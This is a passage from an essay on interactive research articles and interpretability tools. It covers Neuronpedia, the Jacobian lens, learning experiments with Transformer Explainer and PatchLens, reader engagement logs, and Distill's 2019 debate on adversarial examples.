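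The same post introduces a viewer, built with OpenAI, for a model that writes Python code and has most of its connections set to zero. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim made a separate reference site for individual weights in that model. They want to understand a weight well enough to write a short program that predicts when it matters, which is a much stricter standard than finding a plausible label for it.

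Some researchers prefer to run their own tools. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training replacement models, includes a graph interface meant to be simpler than Neuronpedia's and easier for academics to modify. Users can group features, draw connections between the groups and change a whole group at once.

### A recent case: the global workspace

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that language models keep a small set of concepts available for many uses, much as some neuroscientists think the brain does. They find these concepts with the *Jacobian lens*, a method that lists words a layer's activity is likely to make the model say, now or later.

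*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains how it works. Let h be the activity at some layer and position in the text. The researchers measure how a small change in h affects the model's final layer, at the same position or later ones, and average this over many unrelated texts to get a matrix J. The lens is then

scores = W · norm(Jh)

where norm is a standard rescaling step and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for each token. Because J is an average, it tends to pick up concepts that the model could use in many contexts, including ones that it won't mention in its next word.

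On Neuronpedia, readers can operate two of the method's central displays, the list of words for each layer and a swap that replaces one concept with another. In the example, an open Qwen model answers how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spiders" appears at the top of the list, although the word isn't in the question and the model writes out no reasoning. In Anthropic's version of the experiment, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

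Swaps fail quite often, though. In a larger test on Claude, the researchers replaced one concept with another, such as France with China, and checked whether answers about the capital or the language changed to match. The answers did so in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double the strength. Trying a few swaps on Neuronpedia may give readers a better sense of this than a paper's best examples, though on a different model. Neuronpedia found that swaps could easily be too strong for smaller models, and that swapping in fewer layers helped.

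Readers started using the lens for their own work within days. *J-Space* repeats the spider example on Google's Gemma 3 4B, where "spiders" is the top word in layers 22 to 24. An older method, which applies W directly to the layer's activity, finds "spider" only after layer 26. In a comment below the article, one reader describes using Neuronpedia's lens to debug a prompt. The display showed whether the model lacked information or had understood the task but made an arithmetic mistake. *Distill* had hoped for readers like this when Michael Nielsen wrote about turning readers into users.

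Anthropic also asked an interpretability researcher for a public review. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* finds strong evidence for some kind of working memory but treats the lens as a rough approximation of it that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. The reviewer's team reproduced the method on an open Qwen model. In Anthropic's paper, swapping the intermediate concept worked significantly better in the relevant layers than swapping the final answer, but the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the reviewer's prompts.

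### Tools for research or for explanation?

Andy Matuschak, who designs and studies tools for thinking, has an objection to interactive articles as a medium for explanation. He argues that people invented the strongest representations to do research rather than to communicate it. If he is right, an author who waits until the research is finished to look for a good interactive figure has started too late.

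Attribution graphs fit his argument well. Anthropic's team uses the interface in the 2025 papers for its own research, and Ameisen and colleagues built it because they couldn't make sense of the graphs otherwise. The team also reads feature pages to decide on its labels. The Jacobian lens was a research method before Neuronpedia made a public display for it.

Perhaps the best example is a plot that needs no interaction. To study arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 additions from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and drew each feature's activity on a 100 × 100 grid, adapting a plot that other researchers had used for neurons. Before that, they had labelled features from snippets of text and made many mistakes. They thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. These are hard to confuse on the grid, because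 sums ending in 5 form diagonal stripes, while the 6-and-9 feature appears as separate dots. Matuschak may well be right about where good representations come from, but they don't have to be interactive.

A useful research tool can still explain results poorly. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface is fairly complex and takes time to learn, and they tell readers they can skip it. Most readers instead get the explanation from simplified diagrams of grouped nodes, called supernodes. The team drew these diagrams for clarity, but it also formed the supernodes during its research and used them as the units for its experiments.

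Other figures were built to teach. Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) has an interactive introduction to sparse autoencoders, in which hovering over a feature shows the text that most activates it. *PatchLens* (2026) offers non-experts guided experiments on a language model. Of *Distill*'s articles, the one on t-SNE is probably the best counterexample to Matuschak's claim. Its figures were meant mainly to stop people from misreading their own t-SNE maps.

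The survival of research tools since 2021 is also weaker evidence for Matuschak's view than it looks, because researchers will maintain a tool they use every day even if no one else sees it. A teaching figure lasts only as long as someone is willing to maintain it for others.

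## Do readers learn more from interactive articles?

Experiments so far provide modest and uneven evidence that readers learn more from interactive articles. When researchers compared interactive tutorials on AI with PDFs of the same material, readers learned about as much from either. Two other experiments favour the interactive version, but in both, the materials compared also differed in other ways. Ordinary readers also spend much less time on an interactive article than paid participants do, and many never use some of its controls.

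### Interactive tutorials against PDFs

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test. Its 605 participants, recruited online, each got one of four topics: fairness, diversity, the assumptions built into datasets, or language models. For each topic, one group used an interactive tutorial that Google had made for the general public, another read the same explanation as a PDF without the simulations, and a third group got no tutorial.

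All participants answered two multiple-choice questions about a realistic case beforehand and more questions afterwards. In one case, a company uses AI to pick out promising job applicants based on their CVs. Participants had to identify what might go wrong and then choose ways to fix it.

People who used the interactive tutorials improved significantly on three of the four topics. On datasets, for example, their average score rose by 0.14, from 0.53 to 0.67 out of 1. But people who had read nothing also improved, by 0.12, from 0.46 to 0.58. On diversity, the gains were 0.12 with the tutorial and 0.08 without it. Perhaps answering this kind of question once makes people better at it, or the second set of questions was easier.

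To compare the groups properly, Zhao and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts each person's later score:

score after = β₀ + β₁ × (score before) + β₂ × PDF + β₃ × none

"PDF" is 1 for people who read the PDF and 0 for everyone else, and "none" is coded the same way for people without a tutorial, so β₂ is the average difference between the PDF and the interactive version after allowing for what people already knew. The estimate was −0.01, or one percentage point in favour of the interactive version, with p = 0.642. If the two formats taught equally well, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Given the standard error of 0.03, the true difference could plausibly be between about seven points in favour of the interactive version and five in favour of the PDF.

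The estimate for people without a tutorial was −0.04, which wasn't significant either (p = 0.127). This weakens the study as evidence against interactivity. If scores on the questions barely differed between people who had read a tutorial and people who hadn't, the questions were unlikely to detect a smaller difference between two versions of the same tutorial.

In the abstract, however, Zhao and colleagues write that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy across topics", and they leave out the comparison with the PDF. Their claim depends on comparing each group with its own earlier scores. Several of the interactive group's gains were statistically significant when the corresponding gains in other groups were not, but this doesn't show that the interactive group gained more. On datasets, the interactive group and the group without a tutorial had almost the same gains, but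 the p-values were below 0.001 and 0.047 respectively. Zhao and colleagues do acknowledge in the discussion section that the differences between conditions weren't significant.

Some of the detailed scores favour the interactive version. On fairness, its users' scores for choosing solutions rose from 0.61 to 0.78, while PDF readers' scores rose from 0.61 to 0.65. But PDF readers improved more at identifying the problem in the dataset case, from 0.37 to 0.70, compared with 0.46 to 0.65 for users of the interactive version. With four topics and two kinds of question, we should expect a few differences in each direction.

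In the abstract, Zhao and colleagues also claim better transfer to other topics. They inferred transfer when a group scored about as well on other topics as on its own, but a group that had learned nothing could pass this test. It is more useful to compare the groups' scores on the other topics directly, after adjusting for how people did on their own topic. In that comparison, people without a tutorial did worse than the interactive group (p = 0.001), which is decent evidence that reading a tutorial helps. The PDF group didn't differ significantly from the interactive group (p = 0.19), so the comparison isn't good evidence that making the tutorial interactive helps.

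On the language-model topic, scores tended to fall in all three conditions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than fairness or diversity and need more guidance. *PatchLens*, by a different group, raises the possibility that the way the tutorial presented the model was at fault. Neither explanation accounts for the fall among people who saw no tutorial. It seems more likely that the second test had harder questions.

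### Exploring the data or following a story

An interactive article usually combines an author's explanation with controls for the reader. Sarma and Kay, in *Tell don't just show*, tested the two separately. They took four professionally made data graphics and produced four versions of each, with or without a guided story and with or without controls for exploring the data. The story was a fixed sequence of short texts. Participants then answered ten true-or-false questions about facts from the graphic.

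The story raised the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points (95% interval 6.1 to 14.3), or one extra question out of ten. The controls raised it by 2.3 points (−1.4 to 6.0), and even the upper end of that interval is only a little over half a question out of ten. Sarma and Kay conclude that exploratory controls may not be worth including when the aim is to convey a particular message.

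The test probably favors the story, since a story can point readers to the facts that matter and the test measures recall of facts. Bret Victor wanted readers to check whether a conclusion still holds under a different assumption. Someone who forgot every number in his parks example might still remember that the result depended on the admission charge, but a true-or-false quiz on facts wouldn't measure this. The experiment does support Victor's other view, that controls without an author's guidance don't explain much.

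Sarma and Kay also left out controls that readers use to make a prediction, like those in the *New York Times*'s "You Draw It" charts. They note that in earlier experiments by Kim and colleagues, such exercises improved recall. It may matter a lot whether readers only explore or commit to an answer first.

The result for mathematical proofs is more encouraging. In the user study for *Explorable Proofs*, people with interactive proofs answered comprehension questions more correctly and in more detail than a comparison group with a chatbot. An instructor also preferred the interactive group's descriptions of the proofs more often. People in the interactive group opened an average of 10.8 worked examples, while those in the comparison group asked the chatbot an average of 2.8 questions.

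The researchers think the speed of switching between examples may have mattered. They also list other possible causes, including the novelty of the interface and its examples being shorter than the chatbot's answers. A chatbot is a useful comparison because anyone reading a static article can now ask one for help.

### Transformer Explainer

Transformer Explainer is a web page that teaches beginners how language models work. It runs a small model, GPT-2, in the reader's browser. Readers can type their own text, follow it through a diagram of the model, and expand a step to see the calculations. They can also change the temperature, a setting that makes the next word more or less predictable. More than 490,000 people have used the tool since it appeared in 2024.

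Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the main experiment in the revised *Transformer Explainer* paper. They assigned people who knew little about generative AI to study with the tool, a popular illustrated blog post about GPT-2, or a video series by 3Blue1Brown. Participants had up to 45 minutes, then took a closed-book quiz with seven multiple-choice questions. The final sample had 90 people, 30 in each group.

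Users of the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven, which was significantly better than the blog and video groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). Judging by these p-values and the group size of 30, the lead was probably about one question out of seven. That would be a useful gain from a single session, if interactivity caused it.

The statistical evidence is a bit weaker than it looks. Cho and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the expected direction. This is defensible for a comparison planned in advance, but it halves the p-value. A two-sided test would give about 0.042 for the quiz, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The tool's better ratings for learning experience, with one-sided p-values of 0.026 and 0.033, would no longer be significant.

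Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of their 128 participants (30%). Some had failed simple questions about the material, and others had rushed through the quiz or studied for less than five minutes. These exclusions could have biased the comparison, even though it's reasonable to remove people who didn't do the task, because they came after random assignment and the checks differed between groups. One check asked for the range of the tool's temperature slider. If that was harder than the equivalent question about the video, the tool's group would have kept only its more attentive members, and some of its lead would come from the exclusions.

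The largest problem is that the three groups studied different materials. Other people had made the blog post and the videos, with different diagrams and for different audiences, and Cho and colleagues cut the parts that didn't fit the experiment. They had spent more than a year refining their own tool. In an earlier trial with 145 people, 74% preferred it to a blog post, but some found it hard to get started, so the team added a step-by-step guide. Participants in the main study rated this guide as the tool's most helpful feature, followed by the flow diagram. A static article could also include a good sequence of steps and a clear diagram.

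There are some signs that interactivity itself helped. The tool's group did comparatively badly on the multi-layer perceptron, the one part of the model without its own interactive elements. This block processes each token's representation after attention. The group did better on output probabilities, which users could change with sliders. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the controls helped people learn. That is plausible, but the perceptron may also have been a harder topic, or its question may have been harder. They could have tested their own page with the sliders disabled to settle this.

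The most interesting finding may be that the video group overestimated their understanding. They rated it about as highly as the tool's users did, but their quiz scores were as low as the blog group's. One viewer rated their understanding at 4 out of 5 and then couldn't remember the details during the quiz. People can follow a smooth explanation easily and still retain little of it. Cho and colleagues suggest that testing guesses on a live model helps people notice what they haven't understood.

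### PatchLens

*PatchLens* (November 2026) gives some reason to doubt that. The tool of the same name lets beginners change what happens inside a model. A reader enters two similar prompts that each stop just before the name of a city, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. A grid for each prompt then shows the words closest to the model's internal state at each layer and token, using the older method that *J-Space* compared with the Jacobian lens. The reader can drag a cell from the Eiffel Tower grid onto the Colosseum grid, and if that cell carried the relevant information, the answer changes from Rome to Paris. Researchers call this *activation patching*, and it is similar to the test in which Anthropic replaced Texas features with California ones.

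The researchers assigned 61 people without a background in AI to either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers out of 13, and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. This is consistent with a fairly large advantage for Transformer Explainer or with none, so the researchers rightly call the comparison inconclusive.

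Small choices in the analysis also change the gap. The answers to one question all mentioned the model's "weights", a word that PatchLens's guided lessons never use. Without this question, the gap falls from 1.22 to 0.91. With six excluded participants put back in, it falls to 0.54. Participants took no test beforehand, so the two groups might have differed from the start. For example, people in the Transformer Explainer group were more interested in learning about AI.

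PatchLens users answered fewer questions correctly than the other group but rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 against 3.30. The difference in ratings could easily be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that experimenting on a live model doesn't necessarily make people better judges of what they know.

Both tools are interactive, so the study can't measure the effect of interactivity, but it is better evidence of how people use an interactive tool. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The PatchLens group wrote 78 such prompts. Many of these reused the form of a prompt from the lessons. After a lesson on what the model has access to, one person typed, "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday".

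Transformer Explainer also accepts any text, but it opens with a default sentence, and 26 of the 27 prompts that its users ran just added words to that sentence. Nine people never ran a prompt at all. Several participants in the study by Cho and colleagues had praised being able to enter their own words. Apparently people can like having a feature, or at least value it when they use it, even if most users do little with it.

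The researchers conclude that users need examples of good questions, and that an empty text box isn't enough. That seems right, although PatchLens can't display anything without a prompt and its lessons encourage users to try their own, so some of the difference comes from users following instructions. Much the same applies to interactive articles. A slider with a suggestion such as "raise this until the curve breaks" will probably get more use than one without.

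When describing what was confusing or needed improvement, Transformer Explainer users more often mentioned jargon and missing background knowledge, while PatchLens users more often mentioned the interface. PatchLens users found their tool slightly less mentally demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. A new kind of display can make the concepts easier to approach but also give readers something else to learn first, which matches Lindsey and colleagues' warning about their attribution graphs.

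### Do readers use the interactive parts?

Participants in these experiments were doing a task, usually for money. Zhao and colleagues required users of the interactive tutorials to spend at least five minutes on them, but ordinary readers can scroll past a figure or close the page.

According to a widely quoted figure, 85% of the *New York Times*'s online visitors ignore interactive graphics. Gregor Aisch, who produced the number while working there, corrects it in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics*. Aisch had found that about 15% of readers clicked on a prominent button in a couple of graphics from 2015. Aisch mentioned the number in a conference talk, and it passed through another talk and a Medium post before reaching the design site FastCo.Design. By then, the 85% who hadn't clicked the button were described as having ignored the whole graphic.

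Archie Tse, then the newspaper's deputy graphics editor, had drawn practical conclusions from its readers' behavior. According to The Mario Blog's *Interactive graphics* (2016), he said in a talk that readers just want to scroll, and that "something spectacular" should happen if they have to do anything else. He also said designers should assume that nobody will see information that appears only when the mouse hovers over an element. Martin Stabe, the *Financial Times*'s interactive editor, said he spent much of his time keeping interactive elements to a minimum.

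Aisch and Tse agree about design: both think that crucial information should be visible without a click. But Aisch thinks the 15% are worth serving, since they may be the most interested readers. This may apply even more to research articles, where a few readers who check the details can matter more than thousands who skim. Authors still can't assume that most readers have seen what is behind the button.

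The best public data on how people read interactive articles come from Conlen, Kale and Heer. They recorded how people scrolled and used the controls in three articles, and published more than 50,000 session logs. The articles covered musical rhythm, guitar tuning, and dimensionality reduction, the family of methods that includes t-SNE. In the table, visits include all devices, while the other figures are for desktop readers only.

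| Article | Visits | Median time on page | Reached the end | Use of the main figure | Use of further controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat Basics* | 10,000 | 86 seconds | 73% | 85% played a rhythm | 54% used audio links in the text |
| *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* | 7,055 | 116 seconds | 76% | Half inspected at least 4 artworks | About 45% opened details of an algorithm |
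| *How To: Tune a Guitar* | 55,193 | 78 seconds | 45% | Half plucked strings at least 22 times | 14% played an example of beat frequencies |

These readers were much more active than one would expect from the *Times*'s 15%. But most of them had come from places such as Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News, where people share interactive articles because they are interactive, whereas the *Times*'s readers had come for the news. The measurements also differ, because moving the mouse over a figure in the rhythm article was enough to play a sound. Some of the 85% may have played one by accident.

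In the logs, readers also used central figures much more than optional ones. Most people tried the guitar, but only 23% tuned all six strings, and 2% adjusted the example of beat frequencies. Conlen and his colleagues conclude that readers will use a figure when it is essential to the story. Among readers who reached the end of the article on dimensionality reduction, 41% never opened the other algorithms and so missed some of the content.

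Of the three articles, that one is the closest to *Distill*'s. It had a slider that changed how the artworks were arranged. At least half of the readers never touched it. Many of those who did dragged it to the other end, and only about 5% of readers alternated between moving the slider and looking at the artworks. Very few seem to have used it for the cycle of prediction and testing that Snyder, Stone and Heer describe. One of the article's authors had said beforehand that if people only used the two ends, a button might have been better.

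Half of the desktop readers left within about two minutes. Phone users spent even less time, with medians between 20 and 41 seconds, although many of the interactive features were disabled or static on their screens. Plenty of people open a page and find it isn't for them, so a short visit isn't necessarily a failure. But the experiments measure what people learn after working through the material, and most visitors to these pages can't have read them carefully.

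In three field experiments on a popular news and opinion site and a gallery of data visualisations, Boy, Détienne and Fekete added introductory stories to interactive graphics, expecting readers to explore the data more (*Storytelling in Information Visualizations*, 2015). The stories didn't seem to increase exploration. Sarma and Kay point out that we can't conclude much about understanding from this, because more clicks don't necessarily mean more learning. Their own experiment suggests that a story can help people remember facts, so it may be useful even if it doesn't get them to explore more.

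Zhao and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between how much people interacted with a tutorial and how much they improved. One of the few exceptions was a moderate correlation for one kind of activity in the fairness tutorial (r = 0.36), but this could be because motivated people both click more and learn more. Click counts are a poor measure of how much readers learn from an article, though they are easy to collect and can reveal controls that nobody uses.

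*Visual Narrative Flow* (McKenna, Riche et al., 2017) reports an online study with 240 participants in which the visuals and the feedback during navigation, such as animated transitions, affected how engaged readers felt. Whether readers moved in separate steps or continuously may not have mattered, so an author can probably let them scroll, which they want to do anyway, and change the figure as they go.

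### Experts, memory and alignment topics

None of the three experiments on AI tutorials tested researchers. Cho and colleagues recruited beginners, and *PatchLens* excluded people with formal AI training. An expert might need less help from a figure and more access to the data behind it, so results from beginners could overestimate or underestimate the benefit to an interpretability researcher reading a page of features.

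The three experiments also tested people immediately after they studied. Months later, people who had played with a model might remember more, or both groups might have forgotten nearly everything. Retention matters for research debt because an explanation saves much less time if readers have to learn the idea again. Several people in Cho and colleagues' video group said they had trouble retaining what they had watched, and some suggested adding quizzes or activities. Short quizzes might provide part of the benefit of interactivity for much less work.

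The studies cover almost no alignment topics. Fairness and biased datasets are related, but readers of an article about whether a model is hiding its intentions have to judge more indirect and disputed evidence. PatchLens comes closest because it teaches an interpretability technique, but its quiz covered general facts about language models so that both groups had a chance to answer it. The quiz didn't test whether people understood what activation patching can and can't prove.

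Readers' ratings of their own understanding wouldn't fill this gap. Before building PatchLens, the researchers ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students tried an interpretability technique. The students who had been most confident that they understood language models became less confident, which the researchers see as a healthy correction. An article about uncertain evidence might also succeed by making readers less sure of themselves, and an ordinary feedback form would make that look like a failure.

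A better experiment would compare two versions of the same article, identical except that one has its figures frozen at settings chosen by the author. Conlen suggests that authoring software could assign readers to versions automatically. Sample size would be a problem for specialist topics. With 61 people, the *PatchLens* study could reliably detect a difference of at least 2.2 questions out of 13. The smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so reliably detecting the observed difference of 1.22 questions would take about 200 people. It is easy to recruit that many paid beginners but much harder to recruit that many alignment researchers, especially if they have to return three months later for a second test.

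## Do interactive articles help to find and correct errors?

A reader might find a mistake in an interactive article by using a figure to look at cases the author didn't select, rerunning the code or data, or publishing a reply that appears beside the article. Almost all the corrections and replications that researchers have documented came from code and replies. Still, inspecting unselected cases can be a powerful check, as a short calculation shows.

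### Random cases and chosen ones

Suppose that an author labels a feature "Paris", and that the label is wrong for 20% of the text that activates the feature. If a reader looks at ten random activations, the probability that at least one contradicts the label is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Ten examples chosen by the author may contain no failures, even if the author is honest. If the label fits all of the strongest tenth of activations but fails on two-ninths of the rest, it fails on 20% overall, yet a list of the ten strongest activations would include none of those failures.

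If the label is wrong only 5% of the time, though, ten random cases include a failure with probability 0.40, and a reader needs 59 cases to raise that probability to 0.95. If the label is wrong 1% of the time, the reader needs 299. Readers also have to recognise the failures they see. If they notice only half, the probability of 0.89 in the first example falls to 0.65.

Readers also can't use a sample of activations to find text about Paris that should activate the feature but doesn't. They need to enter their own sentences, which Neuronpedia lets them do.

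Random sampling also fails if the data are too narrow. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical translation model whose training data mention male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that activates on these sentences might represent doctors or men, and no number of samples from the same data will distinguish the two, though a single sentence about a female doctor might. The paper also cites a real case in which a "refusal" feature that researchers found using chat transcripts failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

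Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described a similar problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The sentences that most activated a neuron often seemed to share one simple idea, but sentences from another dataset suggested a different one for the same neuron. A figure that draws random examples from one dataset would have the same problem.

Looking through many cases sometimes exposes an error. In its July 2025 updates, Anthropic describes a feature in a model of proteins that activates on a pattern called a Nudix box. Most of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had that label in the Swiss-Prot database, but one did not. When the researchers checked the protein's structure and other databases, they found that Swiss-Prot had missed the pattern. Similarly, Anthropic's grid of all 10,000 additions exposed wrong labels that the team had given to arithmetic features.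 But researchers doing their own work, rather than readers of a finished article, found these errors.

### The 2019 discussion in Distill

*Distill*'s most thorough public check was of a paper it hadn't published. An *adversarial example* is an image with changes too small for people to notice that make a network misclassify it. In May 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes exploit real patterns in the data, which help a network classify images but are invisible to people. Many researchers had previously regarded the misclassifications as bugs, caused by things like overfitting to the training data.

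They called these patterns non-robust features. Here a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, so it belongs to the data rather than to a network's activity. Let the label y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

useful: average of y·f(x) > 0

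robust: average of the minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ) > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

One surprising experiment in the paper used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard network put it in the next class on the list, then gave it that wrong label. A person might see an ordinary picture of a dog labeled "frog". A new network trained only on these images classified 43.7% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers chose each target class at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%. In the first version, the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so the network seemed to have learned from the invisible changes.

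In another experiment, they built a training set that kept only the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way also had some resistance.

*Distill* published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) three months later. Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert had invited comments from experts, including some who were already working on the results, and the original paper's authors replied to each of the six comments. Some commenters spent weeks on their experiments. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, separately reimplemented the experiment with mislabelled images and got it to work. None of the replication attempts failed, which Engstrom and colleagues attribute partly to the release of the original paper's code, models and datasets.

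#### Some are bugs too

The most important objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. A standard attack changes an image x to reduce L(f, x, t), the error that a network f makes when the wrong class t counts as the right answer. Nakkiran instead reduced

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same task and y is the true class. The altered image therefore has to fool f while the other networks still get it right.

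These attacks fooled the original network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with mislabelled images. A network trained on the standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for one trained on the new examples. The second network had learned the wrong labels, and 75.9% of the time it gave the next class on the list. So at least some adversarial examples contain no hidden pattern that helps with normal images.

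*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the paper wasn't meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. The paper's argument needed only some adversarial examples to come from useful features, because those would remain even if every bug were fixed. This defends the argument well, but it doesn't justify the words "Are Not Bugs" in the paper's title.

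#### Leaks and definitions

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the altered images contained faint traces of ordinary, visible features. A simple classifier that could use only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label version, so leakage explained part of that result. On the version with shifted labels it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing. The original authors replied that they had designed the shifted version partly to rule out leakage.

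Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but the 88% seems to come from the wrong column of the paper's results. The paper reports 87.9% for a different set of images and 63.3% for CIFAR-10, which Goh used. With the CIFAR-10 figure, leakage accounts for at least 37% of the accuracy rather than 27%. The mistake doesn't affect the main conclusion, but it is still on the page, although the journal invites readers to report errors.

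In a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh found a flaw in the paper's definition. Take a robust feature g whose correlation with the label is 0.6, and a useless feature h that an attacker can shift by 1. If g and h are uncorrelated and on the same scale, their combination

f = (g + h)/√2

has a correlation of about 0.42 with the label. After the attack, this falls to (0.6 − 1)/√2, or about −0.28. By the paper's definition, f is a useful, non-robust feature, although its useful part is robust and its non-robust part is useless. The authors accepted that their definition allows this, but pointed out that such features couldn't explain the shifted-label experiment. The attack would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the result would associate the useful part with the wrong class.

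#### An argument about what the network learned

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these mistakes still classified 49.7% of test images correctly. Wallace also had a network trained on handwritten digits label pictures of clothes. A second network trained on those pictures and labels recognised digits with 91% accuracy.

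Wallace concluded that the original experiment transferred what one network had learned to another through the first network's mistakes. The authors replied that this was their own hypothesis, because the mistakes can transfer useful features only if they depend on those features. They also pointed to Nakkiran's attacks, where the labels again matched a network's predictions but the new network learned nothing useful about normal images. Both sides accepted the experiments but disagreed about whether Wallace's description was an alternative to the authors' explanation.

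The other two comments were less direct challenges. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that the field paid too much attention to tiny changes, since training against them could make networks worse at handling other problems. In one test, such training reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Reiichiro Nakano found that a robust network was better at redrawing photographs in the style of a painting, which led the authors to run further experiments.

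#### What changed

The authors revised the paper within a week. They added references to Goh and Nakkiran, and changed an equation so that robust features had approximately, rather than exactly, zero correlation with the random labels. They also argued more cautiously that attacks *can* transfer between networks because of non-robust features, and cited Nakkiran's result as support. But they kept the title, and the abstract still attributes adversarial examples directly to non-robust features, so someone who reads no further could easily believe they were making a claim they said they hadn't meant to make.

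The machine learning conference NeurIPS also reviewed the paper in 2019. The meta-reviewer called it "a very good paper", reported early agreement among the reviewers, and asked the authors to make the changes they had promised. One reviewer asked how the method avoids overfitting and what the generated images look like. These are sensible questions, but the *Distill* commenters trained new networks to answer their own. *Distill*'s editors later wrote that reviewers would spend "orders of magnitude more energy" when they thought a review mattered to the community.

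None of the six comments needed an interactive figure. Goh's plots of usefulness against robustness probably come closest to needing one, but readers can derive the flaw in the definition from the formula. The discussion is evidence that open code and published replies help to find and correct errors, but an ordinary journal could also provide both.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenged the idea that non-robust features are generally useful, because they transfer poorly to other kinds of training. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that adversarial examples arise from *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than its dimensions can keep separate. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts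 using very small models, where training against attacks makes a model drop its non-robust features. The model then has fewer features to store, which reduces superposition.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues mostly support the compromise from 2019. They reproduced the original experiments and found both kinds of adversarial example. Very small changes often exploited bugs in one network, while larger ones mainly exploited useful patterns. As a check, they randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured the images. Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but 86% of those designed not to transfer returned to the correct label.

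Crawford and colleagues also found a limit that the 2019 discussion had left mostly untested. At a common attack strength, a network trained on the supposedly robust dataset was only 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly to resist attacks. Nakkiran had replicated part of this experiment in 2019 but reported only that the networks seemed non-trivially robust.

### Replications of the Transformer Circuits articles

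In 2022, Anthropic repeated *Distill*'s experiment with outside comments by publishing *Toy Models of Superposition* with comments and replications from invited researchers. The paper's models are small enough for a reader to train on an ordinary computer, and a public notebook reproduces a few of the figures. In a code companion also called *Toy Models of Superposition*, keltin13 (2024) set out to replicate every plot and rewrote the training code a couple of times.

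Large models are harder to check, but readers can try the same method on smaller ones. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied Anthropic's attribution-graph method to GPT-2 Small, using a mechanism that researchers already understood. A known mechanism makes a better test than an unknown one because researchers can compare the graph with an independent answer. The replication tests the method but can't confirm what Anthropic found in Claude.

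Neel Nanda co-authored the 2021 paper that began the Thread. In his three-hour video commentary, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he says which parts of the paper he thinks do or don't replicate. Readers of the paper would probably want to know this, but the video is on Nanda's own website. *Distill*'s 2019 discussion linked every comment to the others and to the authors' replies, which made criticism much easier to find.

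A static post can also attract replications. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduces part of a forum post on separating features. The original code was proprietary, but the replicators published new code so that others could test and extend the method. One of the original authors answered questions, and two other people had also replicated the work. The author's help and the small scale of the experiment seem to have mattered more than the format.

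This record probably understates how much interactive figures help readers find errors. If a reader notices a wrong label on a feature page and emails the author, or just stops believing the claim, there may be no public trace. Replications are more likely to leave a public record, because researchers get some credit for them.

### Can figures mislead?

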